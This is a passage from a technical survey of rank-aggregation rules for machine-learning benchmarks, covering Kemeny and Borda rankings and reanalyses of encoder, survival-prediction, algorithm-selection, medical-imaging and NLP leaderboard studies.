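Here $\pi_0$ is the correct ranking, *r* is the ranking on one dataset, *d* is the Kendall distance, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A ranking becomes less likely with each pair it orders incorrectly. A larger θ means less noise, and with θ = 0 all rankings are equally likely.

If the datasets are independent, the probability of all their rankings together is the product of the separate probabilities. Its logarithm is

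$$-\theta \sum_{d'=1}^{m} d(r_{d'}, \pi_0) - m \log Z$$

where $r_{d'}$ is the ranking on dataset *d′*. *Z* doesn't depend on which ranking is correct, so for any positive θ the most likely $\pi_0$ is the one with the smallest summed distance, the Kemeny ranking.

The model fits benchmarks poorly when methods suit different kinds of data. It treats each dataset's ranking as a noisy copy of a single ranking, but in *STRABLE* the rankings on tables with short text and tables with long text were almost unrelated. The worked example also seems to contain two groups, datasets 1 to 3 and datasets 4 and 5. The Kemeny ranking favors the larger group, which may not be the larger group in practice.

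Even where the Mallows model holds, it is only a weak reason to prefer the Kemeny ranking to average rank. Ali and Meila note that the Borda count, which orders methods the same way as average rank, is asymptotically optimal under this model, so it also recovers the correct ranking given enough rankings. If the model holds, the two rules can therefore differ only because there are few datasets.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, had six language models rank one another's answers, combined the six rankings for each question under several voting rules, and compared the results with human preferences from Chatbot Arena. They chose Kemeny-Young as their default because it agreed best with the human ranking in their tests. On a set of general questions, its average correlation with that ranking was 0.37, against 0.34 for Copeland's method, which counts how many opponents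 each candidate beats by majority, and 0.30 for the Borda count. Measured by Kendall's tau, though, Kemeny-Young scored 0.36, almost the same as the Borda count at 0.35 and Dodgson's rule at 0.37. These differences are much smaller than the variation between questions, which has a standard deviation of about 0.35. The six models also judged the same answers, a setting much closer to the Mallows model than a benchmark made of different datasets.

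### An integer program with ties and missing results

Checking every ordering soon becomes impossible as the number of methods grows. The 32 encoder configurations that Matteucci and colleagues compared have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, so they used an integer program, which represents the ranking with yes-or-no variables whose best values a solver finds. Their program follows *A new binary programming formulation and social choice property for Kemeny rank aggregation* (Yoo and Escobedo, 2020) and also allows ties and missing results.

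The variable $C_{ih}$ is 1 if the consensus ranking places method *i* at least as high as method *h*, and 0 otherwise. If both $C_{ih}$ and $C_{hi}$ are 1, the two methods tie. The program is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \sum_{i \neq h} S_{ih}\,(2C_{ih} - 1) \\
\text{subject to}\quad & C_{ih} \ge C_{ik} + C_{kh} - 1 \\
& C_{ih} + C_{hi} \ge 1 \\
& C_{ih} \in \{0, 1\}
\end{aligned}$$

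The first constraint prevents cycles. If *i* is at least as high as *k*, and *k* at least as high as *h*, then *i* must be at least as high as *h*. The second makes sure that the ranking covers every pair. The coefficients come from the individual datasets:

$$S_{ih} = \sum_{d} \frac{a_{ih}^{d}}{n_d(n_d - 1)}$$

Here $n_d$ is the number of methods with a result on dataset *d*. The entry $a_{ih}^d$ is 1 if *i* did at least as well as *h* on that dataset, −1 if it did worse, and 0 if either result is missing. Matteucci and colleagues print 0 instead of −1 for a loss, presumably by mistake, because no coefficient would then be negative and the solver could always reach the maximum by declaring all methods tied.

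If a dataset ranks one member of a pair above the other, the consensus ranking gains 2 units for the same order, loses 2 for the opposite order, and gets 0 for a tie. If the dataset ties the pair, the consensus gains 2 for a tie and gets 0 for either strict order. When there are no ties, the divisor converts these units to Kendall's tau, so the program maximises the sum of the taus between the consensus and the datasets. In the worked example, the ranking A, C, B, D, E, F has a sum of 2.07, which is an average tau of 0.41.

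The divisor also gives each dataset the same maximum contribution of 1, however many methods have results on it, so each pair counts for more on a dataset with missing results. If only three of six methods have results on a dataset, each of its three pairs has five times the weight of a pair on a complete dataset. Dividing by the same number for every dataset would weight all pairs equally, but datasets with many missing results would then have less influence.

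A zero for a missing result means that the dataset does not count in any comparison involving that method. *A New Correlation Coefficient for Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings* (Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield, 2018) builds this neutral treatment into its measure of agreement, which assumes nothing about items that a voter did not rank. The treatment is reasonable if the gaps are unrelated to performance. But if a method crashes on the datasets that are hard for it, neutral treatment leaves out those defeats, unlike the baseline scores that *fev-bench* fills in. The choice probably mattered little in the encoder benchmark, where 61,812 of the 64,000 runs finished.

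### How hard the ranking is to compute

Finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard, so no algorithm can do it in polynomial time on every input unless P = NP. In the proof, each method is a point, and an arrow runs from the winner of each pairwise majority to the loser. A ranking can agree with every majority only if the arrows form no cycle, so finding a Kemeny ranking means removing arrows with the smallest total margin until no cycle is left. This is the feedback arc set problem, which has long been known to be NP-hard.

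Finding a Kemeny-Young ranking is NP-hard even with only three datasets. With two, the problem is trivial, because the ranking on either dataset is optimal. Researchers already knew that the problem is NP-hard with four. *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters* settled the case of three in July 2026, after it had been open for 25 years.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case as the number of methods grows, and most benchmarks compare a few dozen methods at most. Ali and Meila tested 104 algorithms and combinations of algorithms on simulated rankings, ski races and web search results. A commercial solver found the best ranking in every instance. For 50 items and 100 almost random rankings, it took about 20 seconds on an eight-core computer of the time. A local search, which repeatedly moves one item to its best position, found rankings as good or nearly as good about 100 times faster,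 but without proof that they were optimal.

Exact methods have since solved much larger problems. Yoo and Escobedo solve some large instances by breaking them into smaller parts, even when the rankings contain ties. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation problem* first identifies pairs of candidates whose order is the same in every optimal ranking, then passes only the remaining pairs to the solver. This lets it handle up to a thousand candidates.

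Computing time can still be a problem when a study needs many rankings. Matteucci and colleagues' program took minutes to compute each Kemeny-Young ranking, far longer than the other rules they tried. They therefore left the method out of an analysis that compared rankings from 100 pairs of dataset samples for every combination of settings.

How difficult a problem is also depends on how much the individual rankings agree. Ali and Meila distinguish three situations:

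- **Strong consensus.** Most of the rankings resemble one central ranking. Many algorithms find the optimum, and the Borda count is good enough.
- **Weak consensus.** The rankings agree to some extent, often only about the top places. A better algorithm can find a noticeably better ranking.
- **No consensus.** The rankings look almost random, or they fall into groups that each have a consensus of their own. Adding a single ranking can change the result completely, and several very different rankings may be optimal or nearly so.

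In the last case, they advise saying that no ranking can summarise the data, or looking for consensus within groups, unless somebody has to make a decision anyway. This seems right for benchmarks too. A solver's proof that a ranking is optimal shows only that no other ranking has fewer contradictions, and the optimal ranking may still have many. In the worked example, it contradicts the datasets on 22 of 75 comparisons.

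They also suggest a quick test for whether a better algorithm is worth running. The test divides the Borda ranking's number of contradictions by the lower bound, which is the sum of the smaller counts over all pairs. If the ratio is close to 1, the Borda ranking is nearly optimal. The ratio was below 1.02 on all their simulated data, with either strong consensus or none. In the worked example it is 24/22, or 1.09.

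### The Borda count as a substitute

The Borda count often comes close to the minimum number of contradictions. In Ali and Meila's experiments it came within 2.5%, although they also mention possible improvements of 10 to 12% for problems with weak consensus. Copeland's method was slower but consistently better. *Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (2026) reports a similar advantage for Copeland's method over an algorithm that ranks candidates by their total losses, which is equivalent to the Borda count for complete rankings. On the worked example, Copeland's method finds the Kemeny ranking, since A beats five opponents by majority, C four, B three, D two, E one and F none.

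A ranking can have only slightly more contradictions than the Kemeny ranking and still have a different winner. In the worked example, the Borda ranking has only two more, yet it puts B first. That error may be acceptable to someone who wants a good overall summary of 300 search results, but in a benchmark the winner is often the main result.

Colombo and colleagues argue for the Kemeny ranking as the ideal, but because it is NP-hard to compute, they use the Borda count in all their ranking procedures. Their reasons include its speed, its good behaviour under the Mallows model, and a proof that its ranking never has more than five times the minimum number of contradictions. That guarantee is too weak to be useful here, because even a completely reversed ranking would satisfy it. The worst possible ordering of the worked example, F, E, D, B, C, A, has 53 contradictions, only 2.4 times the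 minimum.

The approximation was also probably unnecessary for problems of that size. Their simulations have 20 systems, and Ali and Meila's solver ranked 50 items exactly in 20 seconds. On their small example with three methods and six tasks, both rules return C, B, A, so the substitution makes no difference. But in general, their experiments are evidence about average rank, and the Young-Levenglick theorem doesn't support that rule.

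## The categorical-encoder benchmark that compared ten aggregation rules

A categorical encoder converts columns of categories, such as job titles or company names, into the numbers that most learning algorithms need as input. For example, one-hot encoding gives each category its own column of ones and zeros, and target encoding replaces each category with the average outcome in the training rows that contain it.

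Matteucci and colleagues suspected that earlier comparisons recommended different encoders partly because they used different aggregation rules. In their example, *Similarity encoding for learning with dirty categorical variables* (Cerda, Varoquaux and Kégl, 2018) used average rank and recommended an encoder that compares spellings, while *Regularized target encoding outperforms traditional methods in supervised machine learning* (Pargent, Pfisterer and colleagues, 2021) used a Kemeny ranking and recommended a form of target encoding.

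### What else differed between the two studies

Cerda and colleagues work with "dirty" columns, where typos and variant names produce many categories for the same thing. One of their datasets, on payments to doctors, lists Pfizer under six company names. Their encoder has one column per category, like one-hot encoding, but fills it with the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the row's name and that category. It splits each name into runs of three letters, then divides the number of runs that two names share by the number found in either. "Paris" and "Parisian" share three of six runs, so their similarity is 0.5. For each of seven datasets, they ranked the encoders by median score over 100 random splits, then averaged each encoder's ranks across the datasets. The three-letter encoder came first with both boosted trees and ridge regression, a linear method.

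Pargent and colleagues used 24 datasets. Their overall winner, GLMM encoding with five-fold cross-validation, came first with four of the five learning algorithms. It is a target encoder with two safeguards against overfitting. It pulls the averages of rare categories towards the overall average, and it computes the value for each training row from data that exclude that row.

Pargent and colleagues use a nonstandard Kemeny ranking, in which one encoder beats another on a dataset only if a t-test gives a one-sided p-value below 0.05. The consensus ranking is the one that disagrees least with these test results. If a dataset has no significant differences, placing any encoder above another counts as a disagreement, so such datasets favour ties. When they combined the results of all five algorithms, nine of the 24 datasets had no significant differences. Several rankings were optimal, although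 the top and bottom places were stable.

The aggregation rule explains little of the conflict, because neither study tested the other's winner, so no rule could have led either to the other's recommendation. Cerda and colleagues tested simpler target encoders but not the GLMM ones, and Pargent and colleagues left out encoders that compare text. In Cerda and colleagues' study, the three-letter encoder was the best on all seven datasets with ridge regression, so mean score, average rank, median rank and the Kemeny ranking would all have put it first.

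The studies differed in several other ways too:

| | Cerda and colleagues | Pargent and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 7 | 24 |
| Categories in the main or largest column | 100 to over 4,600 | 14 to 30,114 |
| Learning algorithms in the main comparison | 2 | 5 |
| Measure for two-class problems | Average precision | Area under the ROC curve |
| Columns that receive the tested encoder | The most predictive one | All above a size threshold |

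### The design of the benchmark

Matteucci and colleagues compared 32 encoder configurations on 50 two-class datasets. An encoder's quality cannot be measured directly, so they trained a learning algorithm on the encoded data and scored its predictions. They used five algorithms (decision trees, boosted trees, support vector machines, nearest neighbours and logistic regression) and four performance measures (accuracy, balanced accuracy, F1 and area under the ROC curve).

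The benchmark used three tuning strategies: no tuning, tuning the algorithm after encoding the training data once, and tuning the whole pipeline with a fresh encoding in every training fold. To save time, it didn't run every algorithm with every strategy.

| Tuning | Learning algorithms | Datasets | Combinations with the four measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 50 | 20 |
| Algorithm only | Decision trees, nearest neighbours, logistic regression | 50 | 12 |
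| Whole pipeline | All except boosted trees | 30 | 16 |

That makes 48 combinations. The abstract by Matteucci and colleagues in the conference proceedings gives 36, the number three measures would give. For each combination, they used ten rules to aggregate results across datasets: mean score, median score, rescaled mean score, number of results within a set margin of the best, average rank, median rank, number of first places, number of last places, a ranking built from Friedman and Nemenyi tests, and the Kemeny ranking.

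Of the 32 configurations, 21 are versions of only seven encoders, each tried with three values of one setting, such as the number of folds. Twenty-four of the 32 are target encoding or a regularised form of it. The benchmark includes Pargent and colleagues' winner but not the three-letter encoder, so it still doesn't compare the two earlier winners directly. In place of the three-letter encoder, it includes Min-Hash, a later encoder that also compares spellings.

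Each run had a limit of 100 minutes. The paper reports that 61,812 of 64,000 runs finished, which doesn't quite match its other figures. The design in the table implies 66,560 runs, and the breakdown of failures by tuning strategy adds up to 5,487, not the 2,188 implied by the reported total. More than 90% of the runs finished on either count. But the breakdown puts 4,303 of the failures among the 32,000 untuned runs, or about 13% of them, so missing results may matter more there. The analysis ignored missing results, and the paper reports that filling them in made no significant difference in preliminary experiments.

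### How much the rule changed the rankings

To measure the effect of the rule, Matteucci and colleagues held everything else fixed. They took one combination of algorithm, measure and tuning strategy, computed the consensus ranking under two rules, and correlated the two rankings. They then averaged over the combinations. If $\pi_{a,c}$ is the ranking from rule *a* for combination *c*, and there are *K* combinations, the similarity of rules *a* and *b* is

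$$\text{sim}(a,b) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \rho(\pi_{a,c},\, \pi_{b,c})$$

where ρ is the Spearman correlation. They did the same with the Jaccard index of the two sets of best encoders. Both rankings in each pair come from the same score table, so any difference between them is due to the rule.

Mean score and median score had an average correlation of 0.8. That sounds high, but with 32 encoders it leaves room for a lot of movement. In a ranking without ties, the squared moves add up to

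$$\sum d^2 = (1-\rho)\,\frac{n(n^2-1)}{6} = 0.2 \times 5456 \approx 1091$$

or about 34 per encoder, which corresponds to a typical move of nearly six places. These two rules are also close relatives. Some other pairs were similar too, but in general Matteucci and colleagues found that different rules gave very different consensus rankings.

The sets of best encoders agreed less than the full rankings did. The worked example has the same pattern in an extreme form. Its four rules have four different winners, so the Jaccard index is 0 for every pair, but some of the correlations are high:

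| Spearman correlation | Average rank | Median rank | Kemeny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.09 |
| Average rank | – | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Median rank | | – | 0.90 |

A low Jaccard index doesn't always mean that two rules give conflicting advice. In the worked example, counting last places leaves A, B, D and E tied for first, while average rank puts B alone first. The index is 1/4, but choosing B follows both rules. Rules that produce many ties will often have a low index with rules that produce few.

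Near-identical versions of the same encoder in the benchmark can also lower the index. If one rule ranks five-fold target encoding first and another ranks the ten-fold version first, the index is 0, but a practitioner would hardly notice the difference. Treating the three versions of each encoder as one would show how much of the disagreement matters in practice.

### Comparison with the algorithm, the measure and the tuning

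Matteucci and colleagues used the same procedure for the other choices, but on rankings from individual datasets rather than consensus rankings. The encoder rankings for decision trees and support vector machines had an average correlation of only 0.3, which corresponds to an encoder typically moving about 11 places, compared with about 13 for unrelated rankings. The performance measure and the tuning strategy also strongly affected both the full rankings and which encoders ranked best.

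The correlations of 0.3 and 0.8 do not show that the algorithm matters more than the rule. A ranking from one dataset is much noisier than a consensus over 30 or 50, and noise lowers the correlation even if two algorithms really favour the same encoders. A fair comparison would apply the same rule to each algorithm's results and correlate the consensus rankings. The two figures are also single examples, not averages over all pairs of algorithms or rules.

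### Repeating the benchmark on other datasets

A benchmark's conclusions should also hold on different datasets. To test this, Matteucci and colleagues drew two equal-sized, non-overlapping samples of datasets, aggregated the results from each with the same rule, and compared the two consensus rankings. They repeated this for 100 pairs of samples, with up to 25 datasets in each sample, or up to 15 for full tuning.

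The correlation between the two rankings rose with the number of datasets. The Jaccard index didn't always rise, so for some algorithms the best encoders could still differ a lot between two samples of 25 datasets. Results were most replicable for logistic regression and least replicable for decision trees.

Among the eight rules fast enough to include (all but the Kemeny ranking and the Nemenyi-based rule), counting first places looked the most replicable. Matteucci and colleagues suggest that its many ties explain this. Ties do inflate the Jaccard index. Two single winners picked at random from 32 encoders have an average index of 1/32, while two random sets of 16 average about 1/3. A rule that tied every encoder for first would score a perfect 1 without distinguishing between any of them.

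This explanation works less well for the Spearman correlation, which averages 0 for unrelated rankings no matter how many ties they contain. If counting first places really does better on that measure too, something else must contribute. Either way, high replicability is a poor reason to choose a rule without also checking how many methods the rule separates.

### The four recommended encoders

Matteucci and colleagues recommend the One-Hot, Sum, Binary and Weight of Evidence encoders for practical use. Sum is a variant of one-hot encoding that uses one column fewer and gives the last category −1 in every column. Binary encoding assigns each category a number and gives each binary digit of that number a column. In *Category Encoders*, McGinnis et al. (2026) list Binary among the experimental encoders in their software library. Weight of Evidence replaces each category with the log-odds of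 a positive outcome.

After comparing ten rules, they base this recommendation on only one of them, average rank, with Nemenyi tests for significance. They pooled the ranks over all datasets, algorithms, measures and tuning strategies. Their charts of the ranks, which list the encoders from best to worst, give these places out of 32:

| Encoder | Decision trees | Boosted trees | Support vector machines | Nearest neighbours | Logistic regression | All |
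|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of Evidence | 1 | 27 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One-Hot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Binary | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Sum | 12 | 25 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

One-Hot and Binary do well with every algorithm. Weight of Evidence and Sum rank near the bottom with boosted trees, but this barely affects the pooled ranking because boosted trees account for only four of the 48 combinations. For someone who uses boosted trees, the boosted-tree column is therefore a better guide than the overall recommendation.

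Pooling also makes the significance tests hard to trust. With 32 encoders and 50 datasets, the critical difference in the Nemenyi test is about seven ranks. If the test treats all 2,080 combinations of dataset, algorithm, measure and tuning strategy as separate datasets, the critical difference shrinks to about one rank. But four measures of the same predictions are not independent evidence, so the true uncertainty must be larger.

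The best encoder for decision trees is One-Hot according to the results section, but Weight of Evidence according to the conclusion. Both statements are in the final version, which Matteucci and colleagues describe as identical to the accepted paper. Weight of Evidence ranks first in the chart, so the conclusion is probably right. The discrepancy matters little because the tests found no significant difference between One-Hot and the other encoders for decision trees.

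One-Hot's good results contradict both earlier studies. Matteucci and colleagues checked this by selecting the results whose settings resembled those of each study. One-Hot still beat Pargent and colleagues' winner with boosted trees, and it did about as well as Min-Hash.

The choice of datasets may explain much of this. In 22 of the 50 datasets, no column has more than ten categories, whereas every dataset in the two earlier studies had a column with at least 14. One-hot encoding works best with few categories because it creates a column for each. Pargent and colleagues themselves found that traditional encoders could compete with target encoding on the 13 datasets with the fewest categories. The studies' conclusions may therefore each hold for different kinds of data.

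### How many datasets are enough

*Generalizability of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci, Arzamasov and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a study's results hold beyond that study. *Kernel-based External Validity of Experimental Studies* (Matteucci and Neumann, 2026) proposes a measure that needs no aggregation rule. It directly compares the collections of rankings from two hypothetical runs of a study, each on an independent sample of *n* datasets. A study is valid at the 95% level if the two collections differ by no more than a chosen tolerance in at least 95% of such pairs of runs.

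The user still has to decide which differences count, by choosing a function called a kernel that measures how similar two rankings are. One kernel considers only the best methods, another the whole ranking, and a third the position of a single method. If the question is which encoder is best, and each dataset has exactly one winner, the squared discrepancy reduces to

$$\sum_i (p_i - q_i)^2$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of datasets on which encoder *i* wins in the two samples.

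Matteucci and Neumann applied this to the results of the encoder benchmark. For the best encoders, the median combination of algorithm, measure and tuning needed about 15 datasets, with a tolerated squared discrepancy of 0.2. This seems much more encouraging than the earlier finding that the best encoders could change even between samples of 25 datasets.

But a small discrepancy doesn't guarantee the same winner. If encoder X wins on nine of 15 datasets in one sample and Y on the other six, and these counts are reversed in the other sample, the squared discrepancy is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. That is well within the tolerance, although counting first places would put X first in one sample and Y first in the other. Even if the winner on every dataset were picked at random from the 32 encoders, the expected squared discrepancy with 15 datasets would be only about 0.13. The pattern of wins can therefore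 be reproducible even when no encoder is reliably best.

They also simulated a study that adds datasets in batches of ten until it has enough, using untuned decision trees, the F1 measure and the kernel for whole rankings. The simulated study stopped at 20 datasets, with an estimated requirement of 13. Continuing to 40 datasets lowered the estimate only to 12. Decision trees had the least replicable consensus rankings in the original benchmark, so the two approaches measure different things. The replicability of the consensus ranking is more relevant to someone who has to pick one encoder.

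These estimates apply to the benchmark's pool of datasets and extend to new data only if the pool is representative. Matteucci and Neumann also gave encoders with missing results the worst rank, whereas the original analysis had ignored them. They did not measure how much this change affected the estimates.

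## Other benchmarks whose results were aggregated again

Researchers have also applied several aggregation rules to benchmarks of survival prediction, solver selection, medical image analysis and language processing. Most of them used scores that others had published, whereas Matteucci and colleagues produced their own scores for encoders.

### Survival prediction under 288 combinations

Nießl and colleagues re-analysed a 2020 benchmark by Moritz Herrmann and others, which compared 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients from clinical and molecular data. They kept the methods and their tuning unchanged and varied four later choices.

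| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or one of eight groups of 8 to 10, split by number of patients, observed events, clinical variables or all variables | 9 |
| Performance measure | Integrated Brier score or C-index | 2 |
| Missing results | Four ways of filling them in | 4 |
| Aggregation rule | Mean score, median score, average rank, or number of first places with near-best results as a tie-breaker | 4 |

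The Brier score penalises wrong survival probabilities, while the C-index measures only whether a method ranks patients correctly by risk. Results were missing when a method failed on some of a dataset's train-and-test splits. The original study used the average of the successful splits if fewer than 20% had failed, and the score of a random prediction otherwise. The alternatives were to always use the average, always use the random score, or use a mixture of the two that depends on the share of failures.

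Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one of the 288 combinations, and four more came second at least once. Even the remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, which ignores all differences between patients, came third at least once. Ten methods also came last or tied for last in at least one combination. But the results were not arbitrary, since a model that used only the clinical variables came first or second in about half of the combinations.

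### Favouring one method step by step

A researcher who isn't deliberately cheating would hardly try all 288 combinations, so Nießl and colleagues also tested a more realistic way to arrive at a flattering result. It starts from the original study's choices (all 18 datasets, the Brier score, the 20% rule and the mean) and improves the rank of one chosen method in four steps:

1. Try the four treatments of missing results and keep the one that gives the method its best rank.
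2. Do the same with the four aggregation rules.
3. Do the same with the two performance measures.
4. Do the same with the nine selections of datasets.

If two options give the same rank, the method's score decides between them. The whole procedure needs at most 16 rankings.

Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across the 288 combinations, and three more finished one place below it. Eleven of the 13 needed at most two changes. So an author who wants a particular method to look good doesn't have to search very hard, and each change could look reasonable when reported alone.

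Nießl and colleagues ordered the steps on the guess that researchers are more willing to change the aggregation rule or how they handle missing results than to drop datasets. When they put dataset selection first instead, it was the only step that helped many of the methods. How much the aggregation rule seems to contribute therefore depends on where it comes in the order.

### What the rule contributed on its own

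The 288 combinations come from applying four aggregation rules to each of 72 score tables. Without ties, four rules can produce at most four winners on one table, so the choice of rule alone can't account for eight winners. Of the 72 tables, 64 contain only 8 to 10 datasets, which makes their rankings less stable than those of the full benchmark.

Nießl and colleagues compared the choices using multidimensional unfolding, which plots every ranking and every method as a point on a plane. The technique places each ranking closest to the methods it ranks highest, so similar rankings end up near each other. The researchers then measured how far a ranking moved when one choice changed and the other three stayed the same.

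Changing the performance measure or the datasets usually changed a ranking more than changing the aggregation rule did, and the handling of missing results had the least effect. But the largest single change came from replacing the mean score with the median. The aggregation rule had little effect when performance was measured by the C-index, or on the groups of datasets with the most patients, events or clinical variables.

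Nießl and colleagues did not expect such a large change in rank when the median replaced the mean. They note elsewhere in the paper that the methods' scores were close together while the datasets differed widely, which probably explains the change. Under those conditions, the ranking by median can depend more on which dataset supplies each method's middle score than on how good the methods are.

The distances are approximate because the plane compresses rankings of 13 methods into two dimensions. They are all measured from the original study's choices, so they compare the mean with each of the other rules but don't compare those rules with each other, for example the median score with average rank.

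In a separate experiment, Nießl and colleagues kept the measure, the treatment of missing results and the aggregation rule fixed, and drew random subsets of 1 to 17 datasets. The rankings varied widely, especially for small subsets. For this benchmark at least, the choice of datasets deserves more scrutiny than the choice of aggregation rule.

### The 2015 ICON challenge

An algorithm-selection system tries to pick the right solver for each hard search problem, since solvers have different strengths. The ICON challenge compared such systems on 13 scenarios, each a collection of problems with a set of solvers. *ICON Challenge on Algorithm Selection* (Kotthoff, 2018) reports the results for eight submissions and three comparison systems.

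Each system ran on ten train-and-test splits per scenario. The organisers measured its running time, the time it lost by choosing the wrong solver, and the number of problems it solved. They rescaled every result so that 0 meant a perfect choice on each problem and 1 meant always using the single best solver. Each system received 390 scores, with lower scores being better, and the submission with the lowest mean was the official winner.

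Kotthoff then ranked the systems in two other ways. First, he treated each measure on each split as a ballot and found the ranking with the highest total Spearman correlation with the ballots. Without ties, this is the same as ranking by average rank, because both minimise the squared differences in position. Second, he ranked the systems by the median of all their scores. The table shows each system's place in brackets, and asterisks mark the comparison systems.

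| System | Mean score (official) | Aggregated ranks | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| zilla | 0.366 (1) | (1) | 0.293 (2) |
| zillafolio | 0.370 (2) | (4) | 0.307 (6) |
| autofolio-48* | 0.375 (3) | (3) | 0.297 (3) |
| autofolio | 0.391 (4) | (2) | 0.300 (4) |
| llama-regrPairs* | 0.395 (5) | (5) | 0.304 (5) |
| ASAP_RF | 0.416 (6) | (6) | **0.286 (1)** |

The other five systems keep places 7 to 11 in all three rankings. ASAP_RF moves from sixth under the mean to first under the median, or from fourth to first if we count only the submissions, and Zillafolio drops four places. Eight of the 55 pairs of systems swap order between the mean and the median, but only three do between the mean and the aggregated ranks.

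The new winner, ASAP_RF, has a median only 0.007 better than zilla's, and the medians of the top six lie within 0.022 of each other. Its mean is 0.050 worse than zilla's, so it leads on the median mostly because the median doesn't reflect the size of its bad results.

The official lead isn't very secure either. Kotthoff drew 1,000 random resamples of the results and describes the ranking as relatively stable, with confidence intervals of about ±0.001. These intervals seem to describe the average over all 1,000 resamples, which gets more precise with every resample drawn. The spread between individual resamples would then be about 32 times as large, giving intervals of about ±0.03. Zilla leads zillafolio by only 0.004. (The comparison is less uncertain than the separate intervals suggest, because both systems ran on the same scenarios.)

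Zilla also wins because of only one of the three measures. It has the lowest score for time lost to wrong choices, but autofolio does better on running time and number of problems solved.

### The challenge with scenarios as voters

Ten splits of one scenario are not independent datasets. Kotthoff also lists each system's rank on each scenario, averaged over splits and measures, so the 13 scenarios can be treated as the voters.

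If we rank only the eight submissions within each scenario, zilla has the best average rank, 3.77. Zillafolio and autofolio follow, both at 3.85, and then ASAP_RF at 4.08. Zilla's lead over zillafolio and autofolio is equivalent to one place in one scenario.

No submission is a Condorcet winner, because the majorities form a cycle. Autofolio beats zilla on eight of the 13 scenarios, zilla beats ASAP_RF on seven, and ASAP_RF beats autofolio on seven. The Kemeny ranking, which has the fewest contradictions, begins autofolio, zilla, zillafolio, despite ASAP_RF's 7–6 majority over autofolio. As in the worked example, the winner of the ICON results depends on the rule. Zilla wins by mean score and average rank, autofolio by Kemeny, and ASAP_RF by median score.

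The mix of scenarios explains much of this. Seven scenarios consist of SAT problems, where a solver must decide whether a logical formula can be true. Zilla is ahead of ASAP_RF on all seven and behind it on the other six. With one fewer SAT scenario, the two would have tied by pairwise majority. This split is more useful than any of the overall rankings to a user who knows whether their problems are SAT problems.

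### Medical image segmentation

In *Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (2018), Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues re-ranked the entries in all 56 segmentation tasks from competitions held in 2015. In segmentation, a program outlines a structure such as an organ or a tumour. Each ranking combines results from the test images of one task rather than from separate datasets, but the same choice of aggregation rule arises.

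They kept the entries and the performance measure fixed and compared two pairs of rules. The first pair was the mean and the median over the images. The second pair was averaging the scores and then ranking the entries, and ranking the entries on each image and then averaging the ranks. In some tasks, almost every team changed place. This could happen even when Kendall's tau between the two rankings was fairly high. In the examples they single out, it was 0.74 for mean against median and 0.85 for the order of averaging and ranking.

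They also resampled the test images and checked how often the winner stayed first. Winners were significantly more stable under the mean than under the median, and when averaging came before ranking rather than after it. This is consistent with the fact that adding a single dataset can make a median jump. It doesn't show that the mean identifies the better method, since a stable rule can still rank the wrong entry first.

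Details of the measure could matter more than the aggregation rule. The Hausdorff distance is the largest gap between the outline a program draws and the correct one, and a common variant uses the 95th percentile of the gaps to exclude extreme errors. In one task, the entry that ranked last of ten on the original measure ranked first on the variant.

### GLUE, SuperGLUE and XTREME

Colombo and colleagues re-ranked three language-processing leaderboards that use mean scores. GLUE and SuperGLUE test English language understanding, and XTREME tests models across many languages. They kept the same scores but replaced the mean with the Borda count, which they used as a substitute for the Kemeny ranking.

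| Leaderboard | Systems | Same winner | Shared systems in the top three | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLUE | 105 | yes | 3 | 0.92 |
| SuperGLUE | 24 | yes | 3 | 0.91 |
| XTREME | 15 | yes | 2 | 0.82 |

A tau of 0.92 means the two rules order 4% of the pairs differently, and 0.82 means 9%. On GLUE, the first four systems stay in the same order, but DIRL rises from eleventh to eighth. On XTREME, PolyGlot falls from third to sixth. Its mean score is 1.2 points higher than Unicoder's, but Unicoder has 35 Borda points to PolyGlot's 34.

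Colombo and colleagues conclude that which systems are best depends on the aggregation rule. Changing the rule did alter the rankings below first place, but it did not change any of the three winners.

They also drew random subsets of the tasks and compared the ranking from each subset with the ranking from all the tasks. The two were closer when the rankings used Borda than when they used the mean. As with the medical images, this is evidence that the Borda ranking is more stable, but not that it is better.

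The changes were much larger in a second set of experiments, which used nine collections of machine-written text, such as summaries and translations, with every text scored by several automatic measures. Three procedures ranked the systems that wrote the texts. The first used mean scores, the second pooled the systems' rankings on every text under every measure, and the third ranked the systems under each measure and then combined those rankings. In eight of the nine collections, each procedure produced a different winner.

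These results are weak evidence about benchmarks with many datasets, because the voters are texts and performance measures, and the measures are on different scales. The correlations also look doubtful, because the second and third procedures both apply the Borda count to the same rankings, yet the reported tau between them is close to zero in most collections and never above 0.28.

### The human baseline in Vote'n'Rank

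*VOTE’N’RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) applied eight voting rules to GLUE, SuperGLUE and VALUE, a benchmark for understanding video together with text. Plurality counts first places. Borda orders systems by average rank, and Dowdall by harmonic mean rank. Copeland scores each system by the number of opponents it beats by majority minus the number that beat it. Minimax chooses the system whose worst defeat by majority is smallest.

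The entry that moves most is the human baseline, the scores of people who took the same tests.

| Rule | Human place on GLUE (30 entries) | Human place on SuperGLUE (22 entries) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 15 | 4 |
| Borda | below 7 | 4 |
| Plurality | 2 | **1** |
| Dowdall | 2 | **1** |
| Copeland | tied for 4 | **1** |
| Minimax | tied for 5 | tied for **1** |

By mean score, 14 systems had overtaken people on GLUE and three on SuperGLUE. Researchers took such results as a sign that the benchmarks no longer had room to measure progress. Rofin and colleagues point out that these researchers were relying on the mean, and that people may still hold leading positions under other rules.

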